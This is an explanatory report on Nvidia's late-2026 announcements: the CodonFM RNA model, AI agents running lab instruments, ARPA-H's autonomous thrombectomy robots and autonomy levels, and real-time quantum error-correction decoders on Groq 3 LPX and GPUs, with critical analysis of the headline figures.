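CodonFM 5B is a model rather than an agent, though an agent could use it as a tool. It works on RNA, the molecule that carries instructions for making proteins. Cells read these instructions in groups of three letters called codons, and different codons can specify the same amino acid. GAA and GAG, for example, both specify glutamate. Geneticists call a swap between them a silent mutation because it leaves the protein's sequence unchanged, but it can still affect how much of the protein a cell makes.

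A model that reads only protein sequences cannot detect such changes. 杨 reports that CodonFM can help researchers identify them. The model has 5 billion parameters, five times as many as the previous version, though a larger model isn't necessarily more accurate.

Nvidia has released the model through BioNeMo, its collection of tools and models for biology. According to Nvidia's account in 杨, researchers have already used it in work on vaccines, antibodies and CAR-T therapy, which modifies a patient's own immune cells. Nvidia writes that the model "unlocks new therapeutic designs" for partners including Therna Biosciences, whereas 杨 describes Therna as exploring possible uses. A design still needs years of testing before it can become a treatment.

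### Agents that run laboratory instruments

Automated instruments normally follow a program written by a person. With an AI agent, a scientist can set a goal and let the agent choose the steps. In a closed loop, the agent also uses each result to choose the next experiment. This can save time between experiments, but errors can build up. If a sensor is miscalibrated, the agent may spend several rounds investigating an effect that isn't there.

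**Medra** has the clearest example of a closed loop. 杨 reports that its AI Experimentalist uses each round's results to adjust the conditions of the next. The work is under development.

**Tecan**, a Swiss company, announced on 2 December that agents can plan, simulate and carry out work on its automation systems. Laboratory staff can use the simulations to catch some errors before a machine moves. Tecan vice president Hal Wehrenberg says such control is "now a reality" and that laboratory managers "remain actively involved". Tecan does not say which actions need a manager's approval or name any laboratory that relies on the system. The company describes OpenShell as a step toward making closed-loop research routine, so it is too early to call this regular use.

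**Danaher**, an American maker of scientific instruments, and Nvidia are exploring how to build AI into a few priority instruments, with small Nvidia computers to process the data (Robinson, *Danaher and NVIDIA Partner to Accelerate Autonomous Science*, October 2026). They may later extend this to more of Danaher's products. The project is still at the planning stage.

Nvidia's vice president of healthcare told Robinson that the partnership would help researchers "compress years of discovery into months". This speedup is hoped for rather than measured. If a round of experiments takes one day of planning and three days of cell growth, an agent that eliminates the planning saves a quarter of the time. A larger gain would have to come from choosing better experiments so that fewer are needed.

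### The ARPA-H collaboration

The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), part of the US Department of Health and Human Services, funds high-risk medical research. Nvidia's summary describes the company's new collaboration with ARPA-H only as supporting "autonomous medical robotics development", with no details of participants, funding or timetable.

ARPA-H already has a program with the same purpose, Autonomous Interventions and Robotics (AIR). The collaboration may well be connected to it, but ARPA-H does not mention Nvidia in its announcement of the AIR awards. The program's budget and deadlines therefore show the agency's goals but not how much Nvidia has contributed or promised.

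AIR mainly targets strokes caused by a clot in a large blood vessel of the brain. In a thrombectomy, a specialist threads a thin tube through the arteries to the clot and removes it. According to ARPA-H's *Autonomous Interventions and Robotics*, only 12% of the 335,000 eligible Americans receive a thrombectomy each year, which leaves about 295,000 without one. More than half the population lives over an hour from a hospital that can do the procedure. ARPA-H estimates that every ten minutes of delay adds 39 days of disability, or about 234 days for an hour's transfer.

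The agency awarded contracts to seven teams in August, as reported in Endovascular Today's *ARPA-H Funding Will Support Teams to Advance Robotics Stroke Interventions* (2026):

- Siemens Healthineers, Philips, Magnendo and the University of California, San Diego are each developing a robot for thrombectomy. Magnendo steers a wire with a magnet outside the body, while the San Diego team is building a soft robot that extends itself through the blood vessels.
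- The software company Kitware is building a virtual testbed for those four robots and will make its data and software public.
- Stanford and the University of California, Berkeley are developing microbots, tiny devices that move through the body. Stanford's is meant to break up and extract clots.

ARPA-H has committed up to $175.3 million over five years, and the teams must meet research milestones to receive the money. Philips can receive up to $33.7 million. Siemens Healthineers can receive up to $31.1 million and will add $5.4 million of its own, MedTech Dive reports.

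The teams are due to demonstrate autonomous abilities on a laboratory bench or in a biological model after 24 months, around August 2028. Fully autonomous procedures in realistic models, animals or human cadavers are due after 60 months, in 2031, so a team could meet every deadline without having treated a living patient.

Nvidia is also involved, along with Microsoft and OpenAI, in a separate ARPA-H project to develop an autonomous software agent for heart care, led by the clinical AI company UpDoc (UpDoc, 2026). Hughes (2026) reports in *ARPA-H to invest $62M to build agentic AI agent for heart care* that the funding could open a regulatory path for later clinical AI.

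### What Isaac for Healthcare contributes

Isaac for Healthcare, the medical version of Nvidia's robotics tools, combines pretrained medical AI models, simulation with Isaac Sim and Isaac Lab, and software that processes sensor data in real time. It comes with two worked examples, one for automating parts of an operation and one for a robot that performs ultrasound scans. Nvidia mentions it in the same sentence as the ARPA-H collaboration, which suggests that simulation and training will be a large part of the company's contribution.

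In July, Nvidia added a medical physics simulator that models anatomy, friction and the contact between a device and the body. Developers can use it to send a virtual catheter through thousands of different arteries, including badly twisted ones. Training a robot's control program now takes less than 120 seconds instead of more than five hours, according to *NVIDIA Launches Open-Source Medical Physics Simulation Framework* (Pennic, 2026). This speed-up of at least 150 times again applies only to training.

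Medical robots also have much less real data to learn from. Nvidia's Open-H collection contains more than 700 hours of surgical video and is the world's largest healthcare robotics dataset, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Nvidia trained its general robot model GR00T 2 on more than 500 times as much video of people. Cosmos-H, a related family of models, generates artificial surgical data to fill part of the gap.

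Nvidia says that open models can help developers build evidence for regulators. This is plausible, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts simulation as supporting evidence for medical devices if the developer shows that the model is credible for the purpose. But simulation could hardly replace a trial with patients for a robot that operates inside the brain's arteries.

### Levels of autonomy

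Guang-Zhong Yang and colleagues proposed a widely used scale for medical robots in *Science Robotics* in 2017. In simplified form:

| Level | What the robot does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no autonomy | Follows the operator's commands | Control every movement |
| 1: assistance | Guides or steadies an instrument | Keep continuous control |
| 2: task autonomy | Performs a single task, such as stitching | Choose and start the task |
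| 3: conditional autonomy | Proposes a plan and carries it out | Select or approve the plan |
| 4: high autonomy | Makes medical decisions during the procedure | Supervise, as qualified doctors |
| 5: full autonomy | Performs the whole procedure | Nothing |

A robot can work far from its operator without being autonomous. Fierce Biotech's *ARPA-H launches program to fund autonomous stroke-treating robots* describes a demonstration by the company Sentante in which an operator in Florida removed a clot from a human cadaver in Scotland. The operator controlled the instruments, so the robot's autonomy was level 0. A robot from Johns Hopkins University reached at least level 2. After learning from videos of earlier operations, it performed parts of a gallbladder removal by itself, but on pig organs outside the body.

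Most hospital robots are near the bottom of the scale. In *npj Digital Medicine* (2024), Audrey Lee and colleagues reviewed 49 surgical robots that the FDA cleared between 2015 and 2023. They placed 86% at level 1 and none above level 3.

ARPA-H wants robots to perform "entire interventions without direct human input", which is level 4 autonomy if a doctor supervises and level 5 if nobody does. Philips's project seems to aim no higher than level 4, because HospiMedica's *Robotic System Aims to Expand Access to Stroke Thrombectomy* (2026) describes it as remote, supervised care. A team could probably meet the 24-month milestone at level 2.

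### An agent proposes a disease gene

Verily's assistant might suggest that changes in a certain gene raise the risk of kidney disease. If it tests all of the roughly 20,000 human protein-coding genes and accepts any link that would arise by chance less than 5% of the time, it will find about 1,000 links even if none is real. Geneticists therefore use a much stricter threshold, about 2.5 in a million, and look for the same link in a second group of patients. Experiments in cells or animals can then show whether changing the gene has the expected effect.

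A geneticist also has to read the papers the agent cites and look for contrary ones it left out. This kind of human check is well established. Expert panels at ClinGen, a project funded by the US National Institutes of Health, for example, rate the evidence linking genes to diseases, from "limited" to "definitive".

Researchers don't need FDA clearance to propose a gene for further research, although they need permission to use patients' data. A company that develops a drug based on the gene needs the FDA's permission to test the drug in people and later its approval to sell it. These existing safeguards apply in the same way whether a person or an AI agent proposed the gene.

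Good evidence of how well the assistant itself performs would be more novel. Verily could give it only data from before a certain date, count how many of its suggestions later research confirmed, and do the same for suggestions from geneticists or a simple ranking program. Verily would have to make sure that the underlying language model had not been trained on the later papers.

### A robot treats a stroke with no specialist in the building

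Suppose a woman with a blocked brain artery arrives at a small hospital 90 minutes from the nearest thrombectomy center. Local doctors scan her brain to rule out bleeding, and a nurse prepares her for the robot. Partway through the procedure, the robot tears an artery. A specialist watching from another city could stop the robot but couldn't treat the patient by hand, and could do nothing if the connection failed. At level 5, no specialist would be watching.

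ARPA-H estimates that a 90-minute transfer would add about 350 days of disability, so a robot somewhat worse than an expert could still leave this patient better off. It probably wouldn't benefit someone who lives 15 minutes from the center. A clinical trial should therefore compare the robot with what would otherwise happen to patients at different distances from the center.

Such a trial also needs to be large enough to detect rare injuries. If the robot treated 150 patients without tearing an artery, the true rate of tears could still be as high as about 2%. Unless the robot was already cleared for autonomous thrombectomy, the developer would need FDA permission to run the trial and FDA authorization before selling the robot for that use.

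None of the AIR teams has reached that point. Siemens Healthineers says its robot is under development and not commercially available, according to the trade outlet DAIC (2026). Sentante's system has an FDA breakthrough designation, which gives a developer faster and closer contact with the agency but not permission to sell. The designation is also for a system that a person controls.

ARPA-H required applicants to address equipment faults, decisions under uncertainty and cybersecurity, according to the consulting firm EverGlade's *ARPA-H Launches the Autonomous Interventions and Robotics (AIR) Program*. It also asked for designs that use existing hospital infrastructure. A small hospital would still need suitable X-ray equipment, staff who can prepare the patient at any hour, and a plan for a torn artery.

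## Correcting quantum computers' errors in real time

Quantum computers could in principle simulate molecules and materials that are too complex for ordinary computers, but their components make far too many errors. The last result in Nvidia's summary concerns the ordinary computing hardware that has to work out which errors have occurred.

### Physical and logical qubits

A bit in an ordinary computer is either 0 or 1. A qubit, the quantum equivalent, can also be in a combination of the two. A physical qubit is the actual device, such as a trapped atom or a tiny superconducting circuit, and stray fields and imperfect control signals easily disturb it. *TCBP-JOBS* (Howe, Maurya and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Nvidia researchers, puts the failure rate at around one in 1,000 operations. Useful algorithms need a rate of about one in 10 billion or lower.

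Quantum error correction closes this gap by spreading information over many physical qubits, which together form one or more logical qubits. Reading a physical qubit destroys any combination it is in, so the computer looks for errors using check measurements, which reveal only whether a group of qubits is consistent. The pattern of results is called a syndrome, and a program called a decoder uses it to work out which errors have probably occurred.

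In the simplest example, three physical qubits should all have the same value. One check compares the first with the second, and another compares the second with the third. If both comparisons find a difference, either the middle qubit has flipped or both outer ones have. If each qubit has a 1% chance of flipping, the first explanation is 99 times as likely, so the decoder chooses it. If the outer qubits were the ones that flipped, the correction flips the middle qubit too, and the logical qubit ends up with the wrong value. The rate of such failures, called the logical error rate, is about 0.03% here, compared with 1% for an unprotected qubit.

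This small code corrects only X errors, which flip a qubit between 0 and 1. Qubits also have Z errors, which change how the 0 and 1 parts combine, so practical codes check for both. A code's strength depends on its code distance, the smallest number of physical errors that can change a logical qubit without changing the result of any check.

Nvidia tested its new decoders on two families of codes. Surface codes arrange the qubits in a grid and need checks only between neighbors. One logical qubit at distance d takes 2d² − 1 physical qubits, or 721 at distance 19. Bivariate bicycle codes need checks between qubits that are far apart, which makes the hardware harder to build, but they fit several logical qubits into one block. The best-known one, the gross code, stores 12 logical qubits in 144 physical ones and uses another 144 for the checks. Even efficient designs need large machines. Stanciuc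 (2026) reports in *Nvidia's new quantum layer cut Fermilab's design work* that the company Iceberg Quantum estimates 1,000 logical qubits would take 150,000 physical ones.

### Why a decoder has to be accurate and fast

A more accurate decoder saves qubits because it gets more protection out of the same code. Howe and colleagues give the example of Tesseract, a slow but very accurate decoder. With Tesseract, the gross code protects its 12 logical qubits about as well as surface codes that use 14 to 19 times as many physical qubits. With either of two faster, less accurate decoders, it only matches surface codes that use 10 times as many.

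One of the two parts of a decoder's speed is throughput, the number of rounds of checks it decodes per second. Superconducting quantum computers complete a round about every microsecond, while machines that use trapped ions or neutral atoms can take a millisecond or more. If the decoder falls behind, the delays grow very quickly. Suppose it needs two microseconds per round on a superconducting machine, and has to decode 10 rounds before the computation can continue. The machine waits 20 microseconds, but it has to keep checking its qubits during the wait, which produces 20 more rounds to decode. The next wait is 40 microseconds, then 80, and the 20th is more than ten seconds.

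Latency is the delay between the last relevant measurement and the decoder's output. For many operations, the computer can record a correction in software and carry on. But for an operation called a T gate, the decoded result of a measurement determines whether the computer has to apply a further operation, so any steps that depend on the result have to wait. *qSink* (2026) estimates that this waiting can take up more than 40% of the running time at larger code distances.

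Nvidia and many other researchers aim for a response within about 10 microseconds. Typical estimates of a useful quantum computer's requirements also use this figure, according to Jin, Yelin and Gu's *Scaling classical hardware for accurate real-time quantum error correction* (2026). A billion such waits in a row would take just under three hours at 10 microseconds each, and more than 11 days at one millisecond each. Even rare slow responses matter, because one late result delays everything that depends on it.

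### How decoders find likely errors

In a surface code, a simple error changes at most two checks, so a decoder can look for pairs. A matching decoder finds the most likely set of errors that would pair up all the changed checks. A union-find decoder grows clusters around the changed checks and merges them until errors inside each cluster can explain its changed checks. *Beyond Blossom* (2026) explains that union-find is simple and quick but does not generally find the most likely set of errors.

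In a bivariate bicycle code, one error can change many checks, so matching doesn't work. Decoders for these codes usually start with belief propagation. Based on the account in *Quantum error correction and fault tolerance* (2026), a tutorial, it goes roughly like this:

1. The decoder starts with a probability for each possible error, taken from a model of the hardware's noise.
2. For each check, it calculates how likely each connected error is, given the check's result and the current probabilities of the other errors.
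3. It combines these estimates to update the probability of every error.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the errors it considers likely explain all the check results, or until it reaches a limit.

An iteration is one pass through steps 2 and 3. In quantum codes, neighboring checks overlap heavily, and the probabilities may swing back and forth without settling. When Howe and colleagues ran ten iterations on simulated data from the gross code, with a physical error rate of 0.3%, belief propagation failed to settle on an answer every time.

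Nvidia uses two remedies. One is Relay-BP, which IBM researchers introduced in *Improved belief propagation is sufficient for real-time decoding of quantum memory* (2025). It chains together several rounds of belief propagation that weight earlier estimates differently, which helps the decoder get out of a loop. The other is Nvidia's own trajectory-calibrated belief propagation (TCBP), in which a neural network with only 529 adjustable numbers uses the whole history of each error's probability instead of just the last value. In one test on the gross code, TCBP reduced the failure rate of a standard follow-up search from 30.8% to 8.2%.

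### What is different about Groq 3 LPX

Groq 3 LPX was in full production by August 2026, according to Nvidia. Nvidia (2026) describes its use for quantum error correction in *Run Low-Latency Quantum Workloads on NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX*, published on 2 December. Groq 3 LPX has 256 language processing units (LPUs) in 16 trays of 16, and each LPU links directly to the other 15 in its tray.

Each LPU has 500 megabytes of fast memory on the chip, so it can keep all the data for a decoding task close to its arithmetic circuits. A GPU keeps most of its data in separate memory chips, and the time to fetch it can depend on what else the GPU is doing. The LPU's compiler, which turns software into instructions for the chip, also decides in advance what will happen in every clock cycle. The same sequence of instructions therefore takes the same time every time it runs.

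At 1.5 gigahertz, 10 microseconds is 15,000 clock cycles. Sending data to the decoder and returning the answer takes some of that time. *Platform Architecture for Tight Coupling of High-Performance Computing with Quantum Processors* (2025) describes a test in which NVQLink, Nvidia's design for connecting quantum processors to its computers, had a latency of at most 3.96 microseconds. With a similar connection, an LPX system would have about 6 microseconds, or 9,000 cycles, left for decoding.

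The fixed schedule makes each iteration predictable, but some syndromes need more iterations than others. A programmer can limit the number of iterations so that the answer always arrives on time. The decoder will then sometimes stop before it has found a good explanation, which raises the logical error rate.

LPX's main advantage over specialized hardware may be flexibility. The fastest decoders today mostly run on field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. Changing the decoder can mean designing a new circuit and fitting it onto the chip. Nvidia argues that LPX lets researchers try new algorithms without customizing the hardware. *An Architecture for Real-Time Quantum Error Correction with Neutral Atoms* (2026) makes the same argument for GPUs. The argument is strong while codes and noise models are still changing.

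### Results for the two families of codes

For surface codes, Nvidia combined TCBP with union-find and compared it with PyMatching, a widely used matching program, running on a CPU. The LPX version was more than 10 times as fast, according to the AI-generated summary at the top of Nvidia's post.

For bivariate bicycle codes, Nvidia used a version of Relay-BP that considers X and Z errors together. This decoder's latency on the gross code was less than a hundredth that of Relay-BP on a GPU, and each iteration was 14 times as fast as on an FPGA.

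According to the summary, logical error rates for both families are similar to or lower than those of the best CPU, GPU and FPGA decoders. This matters because a decoder can gain speed by making more mistakes.

The comparisons with a CPU and a GPU are useful for researchers who already run those programs, but both chips are fairly easy to beat. A GPU is good at decoding thousands of syndromes at once but much worse at decoding a single one quickly. A company building a superconducting quantum computer would more likely choose between LPX and an FPGA, so the speed-up over an FPGA is the most relevant, though it is the smallest of those clearly stated for the gross code.

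### Where the headline figures come from

In its 1 December announcement, Nvidia summarized these results as up to 5 times the accuracy, nearly 14 times the performance and over 20% fewer physical qubits. *英伟达发现Groq 3 LPX意外适合量子计算* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives these figures without baselines.

The 14-fold speed-up is per iteration, compared with an FPGA. Howe and colleagues cite an FPGA version of Relay-BP that takes 24 nanoseconds per iteration on the gross code. If Nvidia had used that version as the baseline, an iteration on LPX would take about 1.7 nanoseconds, or less than three clock cycles. That seems too short for a full iteration, so Nvidia probably used a slower FPGA design or averaged over many decoding tasks running at once.

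The whole response would also speed up by less than 14 times, because the connection to LPX adds a delay. If an FPGA takes 100 nanoseconds per iteration and needs 100 iterations, it finishes in 10 microseconds. At 14 times the speed, LPX would take 0.7 microseconds, plus 4 microseconds for the connection. The total would be 4.7 microseconds, so the answer would arrive about twice as fast. An FPGA can avoid most of the connection delay by sitting inside the quantum computer's control electronics.

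"Up to 5 times the accuracy" most likely means cutting logical errors to as little as a fifth. The FPGA version of Relay-BP is a plausible baseline here too. Jin and colleagues report that it takes up more than half of an FPGA even when it handles the checks for just one type of error. A single fault can cause an X and a Z error together, so a decoder that considers both has more information.

The saving in qubits comes from the decoder's greater accuracy. Reducing a surface code from distance 19 to 17 cuts the physical qubits per logical qubit by 20%, from 721 to 577. Going from 17 to 15 saves 22%. In simulations by Jin and colleagues, each such step raised the logical error rate by a factor of 2.5 to 4.4, depending on the decoder. A decoder that makes a fifth as many errors could therefore make up for shrinking the code by one step, which would save about as many qubits as Nvidia says.

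A 20% saving would let a hypothetical application that needs 100,000 physical qubits run on 80,000. Alternatively, a 100,000-qubit machine could hold 173 logical qubits at distance 17, instead of 138 at distance 19. Both counts leave out the extra qubits needed for operations such as T gates. The saving would be substantial, and Nvidia links it to the federal goal of a scientifically useful quantum computer by 2028. But it would not make any existing machine larger, and building the 80,000 qubits would still be the hardest part.

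Such percentages depend heavily on which decoder the new one replaces. Jin and colleagues report a 62% reduction in physical qubits for their decoder because they compare it with union-find. Union-find would need a surface code of distance 31, with 1,921 physical qubits per logical qubit, to match what their decoder achieves with 721.

### Competing decoders

Jin and colleagues, at Harvard and the University of California, Berkeley, designed their decoder, a neural network called Rapids, together with the FPGA circuit that runs it. They trained the network to work with small whole numbers, so the circuit can replace many multiplications with simple shifts and additions. Different parts of the circuit process different rounds of checks at the same time, like stations on an assembly line.

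On a distance-19 surface code, Rapids takes less than a microsecond per round and responds in about 20 microseconds with one FPGA, or 13 with two. Its most accurate version for the gross code responds in 8 microseconds, within the usual target. That version also makes a sixteenth as many logical errors as the real-time version of Relay-BP. Comparing this sixteenfold reduction with Nvidia's factor of up to five does not show which decoder is better, because the two teams may have used different baselines, noise or test conditions.

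Jin and colleagues also argue that belief propagation scales badly across several chips, because the chips must exchange data in every iteration. At half a microsecond per exchange, 100 iterations would take at least 50 microseconds. An LPU's large memory addresses this problem well for today's codes. Nvidia says one chip can hold the data for several decoding tasks, so the other chips in the rack could work on other logical qubits. A much larger code that had to be split between chips might lose this advantage, although LPX's direct links would help.

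AlphaQubit 2, another neural decoder, can process data from superconducting qubits as fast as it arrives for surface codes up to distance 11, according to *A scalable and real-time neural decoder for topological quantum codes* (2025). But Jin and colleagues point out that its answers can take up to a millisecond, about 100 times the target, so the computation can still be left waiting.

Machines with slower qubits can use slower decoders. The full version of AlphaQubit 2 takes less than 100 microseconds per round at distances up to 27, which is fast enough for neutral atoms and trapped ions. Researchers at the trapped-ion company IonQ argue for using an ordinary processor in *Real-time decoder for a MegaQuOp quantum computer using a single CPU* (2026). (A MegaQuOp machine can carry out about a million quantum operations.) The case for a special rack of 256 chips is therefore strongest for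 superconducting machines, unless a slower machine has too many logical qubits for simpler hardware to decode.

### The figure of 13,000

Two weeks before the Washington conference, Nvidia announced a different decoder, which does not involve LPX and is up to 13,000 times as fast as an existing one. The headline of Nvidia's 16 November release limits the figure to decoding "for error-correction research", but some coverage omitted that qualification. For example, Rojas (2026), in *NVIDIA, IBM and Fermilab pair GPUs with quantum chips for error fixes*, writes that the algorithm is up to 13,000 times faster than "existing methods".

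The decoder, TCBP-JOBS, runs on a GPU. It uses TCBP to rank the possible errors by probability. It then creates 16 slightly different rankings, searches for an explanation with each in parallel, and keeps the most likely explanation it finds. This avoids relying on a single ranking that may be wrong.

Howe and colleagues got the factor of 13,000 by comparing one GB200 GPU with a particularly slow and thorough setting of Tesseract on bivariate bicycle codes. In that comparison, the two decoders' logical error rates differed by a factor of at most 1.57. Against Tesseract's faster settings, the speed-up ranged from 10 to 7,400 times.

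Faster decoding helps researchers evaluate new codes, which requires simulating millions or billions of syndromes and counting how often the decoder fails. Tesseract took 130,257 processor-hours to decode one published set of 24.2 million syndromes, or about 12 weeks on a 64-core server. TCBP-JOBS decoded the same set in 45 minutes on one GPU, about 2,700 times as fast as Tesseract on the server. At that speed, a team could test a new design several times a day instead of several times a year.

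The decoder is still far too slow for a superconducting quantum computer, which would produce 12 rounds of the gross code in about 12 microseconds. The decoder takes 4.08 milliseconds to decode them. Howe and colleagues recommend it for real-time use with trapped ions and neutral atoms. They also found that Tesseract is more accurate at physical error rates of 0.05% or lower. TCBP-JOBS may therefore be less suitable for studying the better qubits that engineers hope to build.

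### From a benchmark to a running computation

A decoder benchmark measures speed and accuracy on simulated or recorded syndromes. It can show that a decoder is good enough in principle, but it doesn't require a quantum processor to use the decoder's output. Nvidia's LPX results are a finished benchmark of this kind. The company's caption for its diagram of LPUs working with a quantum processor calls it "a vision".

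The next step is to connect a decoder to a quantum processor's control electronics. The control-equipment company Quantum Machines has linked its OPX1000 controller to Nvidia's decoder library, CUDA-Q QEC, through NVQLink. To test how fast such a connection can be, Chin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Sub-2 µs round trip between an FPGA and a decoding host*, sent short messages from a control FPGA to a DGX Spark computer and got replies in slightly under 2 microseconds. This is about half the maximum time that Nvidia reported in 2025, and would leave more of the 10 microseconds for decoding. But a fast reply is useful only if it contains the right correction, which this test did not measure.

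A decoder corrects errors during a computation when its results reach the quantum processor in time to affect the next steps. In 2024 Laura Caune and colleagues from Riverlane and Rigetti demonstrated part of this on superconducting hardware. Their FPGA decoder worked on data from eight qubits, and the system responded 9.6 microseconds after nine rounds of checks. That met the usual target, but for a tiny code and a test circuit rather than a useful calculation.

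### Quantinuum's computation on Helios

The American company Quantinuum went further on 2 December 2026, when it published a logical-qubit computation that a GPU decoder guided in real time. Its quantum computer, Helios, has 98 trapped-ion qubits. NVQLink connected it to an Nvidia Grace Hopper computer, which Nvidia had earlier described as Helios's real-time host.

The team combined Bring's code, which stores eight logical qubits in 30 physical ones and can correct any single fault, with a second code. Quantinuum had already decoded Bring's code on a GPU, as it described in *Real Time Error Correction at Increased Scale*. At seven points in the new experiment, a decoded measurement with two possible outcomes determined the next operation, so the computation could take 2⁷ = 128 paths. Helios received the decoder's result in time to carry out the right operation each time, according to the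 company's press release, which Rehman (2026) reproduced in *Quantinuum Demonstrates Real-Time GPU Decoding During Quantum Computation*.

EconoTimes' *Quantinuum Demonstrates Real-Time GPU Decoding for Quantum Fault Tolerance* (2026) reports that the decoder took a median of 1.17 milliseconds over 61,428 uses. It took more than 11.54 milliseconds in 1% of uses and 34.17 milliseconds in the slowest. The simplest version of the circuit took 40 milliseconds, so the decoder was fast enough for Helios. However, its median time would have been more than 100 times too long for the 10-microsecond target. The slowest use took 29 times as long as the median, the kind of variation that LPX's fixed schedule is meant to reduce.

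In a separate benchmark on the same machine, decoding lowered the error rate of the eight-qubit block from 10.79% to 0.719% per layer of operations, a factor of 15. The baseline was the same experiment without the decoder's corrections, so the result measures how much error correction helps, not how a GPU compares with a CPU. The exact values depend on the statistical model the team fitted to its data.

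The hardest test was a Toffoli gate, which flips one logical qubit only if two others are both 1. The team ran it 1,600 times and kept the 1,205 runs, or 75.3%, that passed its checks. In those runs, the three logical qubits gave the expected output 64.6% of the time on average. Random outputs would match about 12.5% of the time, so the gate clearly worked, but it was far too unreliable for a long calculation. Discarding runs also wastes computing time. If a program needed ten such gates and each passed the checks at the same rate, only about 6% of runs would be kept.

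The team decoded the final results of the Toffoli test after the runs had finished. This is a fairly small weakness, because no later operation depended on those results. Only decisions made during a computation need a real-time decoder, and Quantinuum showed that a GPU can make them on a working quantum computer. The company warns that the results may not carry over to larger or more complex computations.

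## The quantum machines involved and the federal goal for 2028

The main code in Quantinuum's computation protected eight logical qubits. The US Department of Energy wants a machine with at least 100 by 2028, and Nvidia says its faster decoding could help the country reach that goal sooner.

### What the Department of Energy wants

The Department of Energy launched its Quantum Genesis initiative on 23 June 2026. It aims to build a "fault-tolerant, scientifically relevant" quantum computer before any other country, and to have researchers using it by 2028 (*Energy Department Announces Initiative*, 2026).

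A quantum computer is fault-tolerant if it keeps errors under control throughout a calculation, including the errors that its own correction steps introduce. "Scientifically relevant" is harder to define, but the department lists chemistry, materials science, plasma physics and high-energy physics as target fields. President Trump also called for scientific uses "on a path towards economically significant applications" in an executive order he signed the day before the launch (Zhang, 2026, *DOE Launches 'Quantum Genesis' Initiative*).

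The department's requirements changed during the year. In May it asked companies about a machine with at least 150 to 250 logical qubits, according to Quantum Computing Report's *U.S. Department of Energy Issues RFI for 2028 Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computer*. The machine had to run at least 100,000 "hard" operations, such as T gates and Toffoli gates, with an error rate of one in 100 million per operation. In June the target was "the low hundreds" of logical qubits. In September the department set the minimum at 100 logical qubits, two-thirds of the lowest figure in the May request, and hundreds of millions of fault-tolerant operations, as reported in FedScoop's *Energy competition aims to 'maximize' US chances in quantum race* (2026).

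The required number of operations is still hard to reach. At one error per 100 million operations, a run of 300 million would average three errors, and only about 5% of runs would have none. A winning machine would need a lower error rate, unless the department lets companies add up operations over many shorter runs.

The September figures are the terms of the Q Competition, which has $215 million in planned funding for domestic firms (Graham, 2026, *Energy launches quantum computer development competition*). Each competitor can receive up to $1.5 million for early milestones. Those that demonstrate 100 logical qubits share $100 million, and two further pools of up to $50 million each are for reaching 150 and 200 logical qubits. That leaves $15 million for the early milestones, enough for ten full awards.

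Only $2.5 million of the prize money comes from the 2026 federal budget, and the rest depends on Congress, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The $215 Million Quantum Race That Took Washington a Decade to Build* (2026). Even the full amount is small for this industry. PsiQuantum, one of several companies trying to build large quantum computers, raised $1 billion in September 2025 from investors including Nvidia's venture arm. The prizes may speed up companies' existing plans, but they will hardly cover the cost of building a machine.

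The department also plans to spend $45 million on a testbed where national laboratories will check what the machines can do. Tanner Crowder, who leads its quantum information work, told reporters that he does not want "a bunch of qubits that can't do much", FedScoop reports. In October the department named eight priority applications, according to its *The Energy Department is Ushering in a Golden Age of American Science* (2026). Ivezic (2026), in *Quantum Genesis Priority Applications*, objects that the department published no benchmarks for them. This is a serious gap because a company could run a small chemistry calculation that an ordinary computer handles easily and call its machine scientifically relevant.

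### NVQLink and CUDA-Q

A quantum processor needs a controller, a box of electronics that sends it precisely timed pulses and reads its measurements. Quantum Machines' OPX1000 is one example. NVQLink is Nvidia's design for connecting such a controller to a computer with GPUs. During error correction, the connection works roughly like this:

1. The controller runs a round of checks on the qubits and turns the signals into 0s and 1s.
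2. A network card writes these results directly into the GPU computer's memory, without waiting for its operating system.
3. The decoder works out which errors have probably occurred.
4. The answer returns over the same link, and the controller adjusts the next operations.

NVQLink is a reference design, so makers of controllers and quantum processors can build their own equipment to fit it. It uses Ethernet, the standard technology for wired computer networks, which makes it cheaper and easier to adopt than a custom connection but adds a few microseconds of delay.

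CUDA-Q is Nvidia's open-source software for programs that run partly on a quantum processor and partly on ordinary chips. A researcher writes the quantum part once, then runs it on a real machine or simulates it on GPUs. Each extra qubit doubles the memory that an exact simulation needs, so simulating an arbitrary program becomes impractical at around 50 qubits. Simulating error correction alone is much easier, because the software only has to track the errors. CUDA-Q QEC, the decoder library, is part of CUDA-Q. CUDA-Q Logical, which Nvidia added in September, is a tool for planning calculations on future machines.

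### What the partners are doing

Nvidia's quantum research center in Boston, NVAQC, has a GB200 NVL72 system, a large rack of linked GPUs. IT之家 reports that Infleqtion plans to install its Sqale quantum computer there and connect it to the GPUs through NVQLink. Sqale uses neutral atoms held in place by light. Researchers will use it to study error correction and programs that combine quantum and ordinary computing. IonQ had already announced plans to bring its Superion 256, a trapped-ion machine, to the same center.

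The center should give researchers useful practice with complete systems, which is hard to get from simulations. But because machines that use atoms and ions are slow, Sqale and Superion won't test the 10-microsecond response that superconducting machines need.

Atom Computing, another neutral-atom company, uses an AI agent for calibration. A quantum computer's lasers and control signals drift, so operators must regularly run test operations and readjust the settings. The agent uses Ising, Nvidia's family of open AI models for quantum computing. IT之家 reports a 15-fold improvement in the "performance" of calibration tasks but gives no unit or baseline. This could mean that a calibration takes a fifteenth of the time or that one engineer can supervise 15 times as many calibrations, but neither would mean that the machine makes fewer errors afterwards.

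If the figure refers to time, the benefit depends on how long calibration took before. A machine that needed three hours of calibration a day would now need 12 minutes and be available for about 13% longer. One company is using the project. Nvidia also reports a separate 15-fold speed-up for a GPU version of the Relay-BP decoder.

Unitary Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source quantum software, has deployed an agent to check submitted error-correcting codes. If a code has a claimed distance of 12, the agent can disprove the claim by finding ten physical errors that change a logical qubit without changing any check. Failing to find such errors doesn't prove the claim unless the agent has ruled out every combination of fewer than 12 errors, which can take too long for large codes.

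Quantum Machines already has a working link between its controller and Nvidia's decoder library, but the platform that Nvidia, IBM and the Fermi National Accelerator Laboratory (Fermilab) announced on 16 November is still planned. It will connect Nvidia's DGX B200 computers to IBM quantum computers, including ones with IBM's Nighthawk processor. Researchers will use it to develop codes, decoders and applications in nuclear and high-energy physics, such as calculating how neutrinos interact with matter. They also want to learn how classical computers can keep up with several linked quantum processors, Rojas reports.

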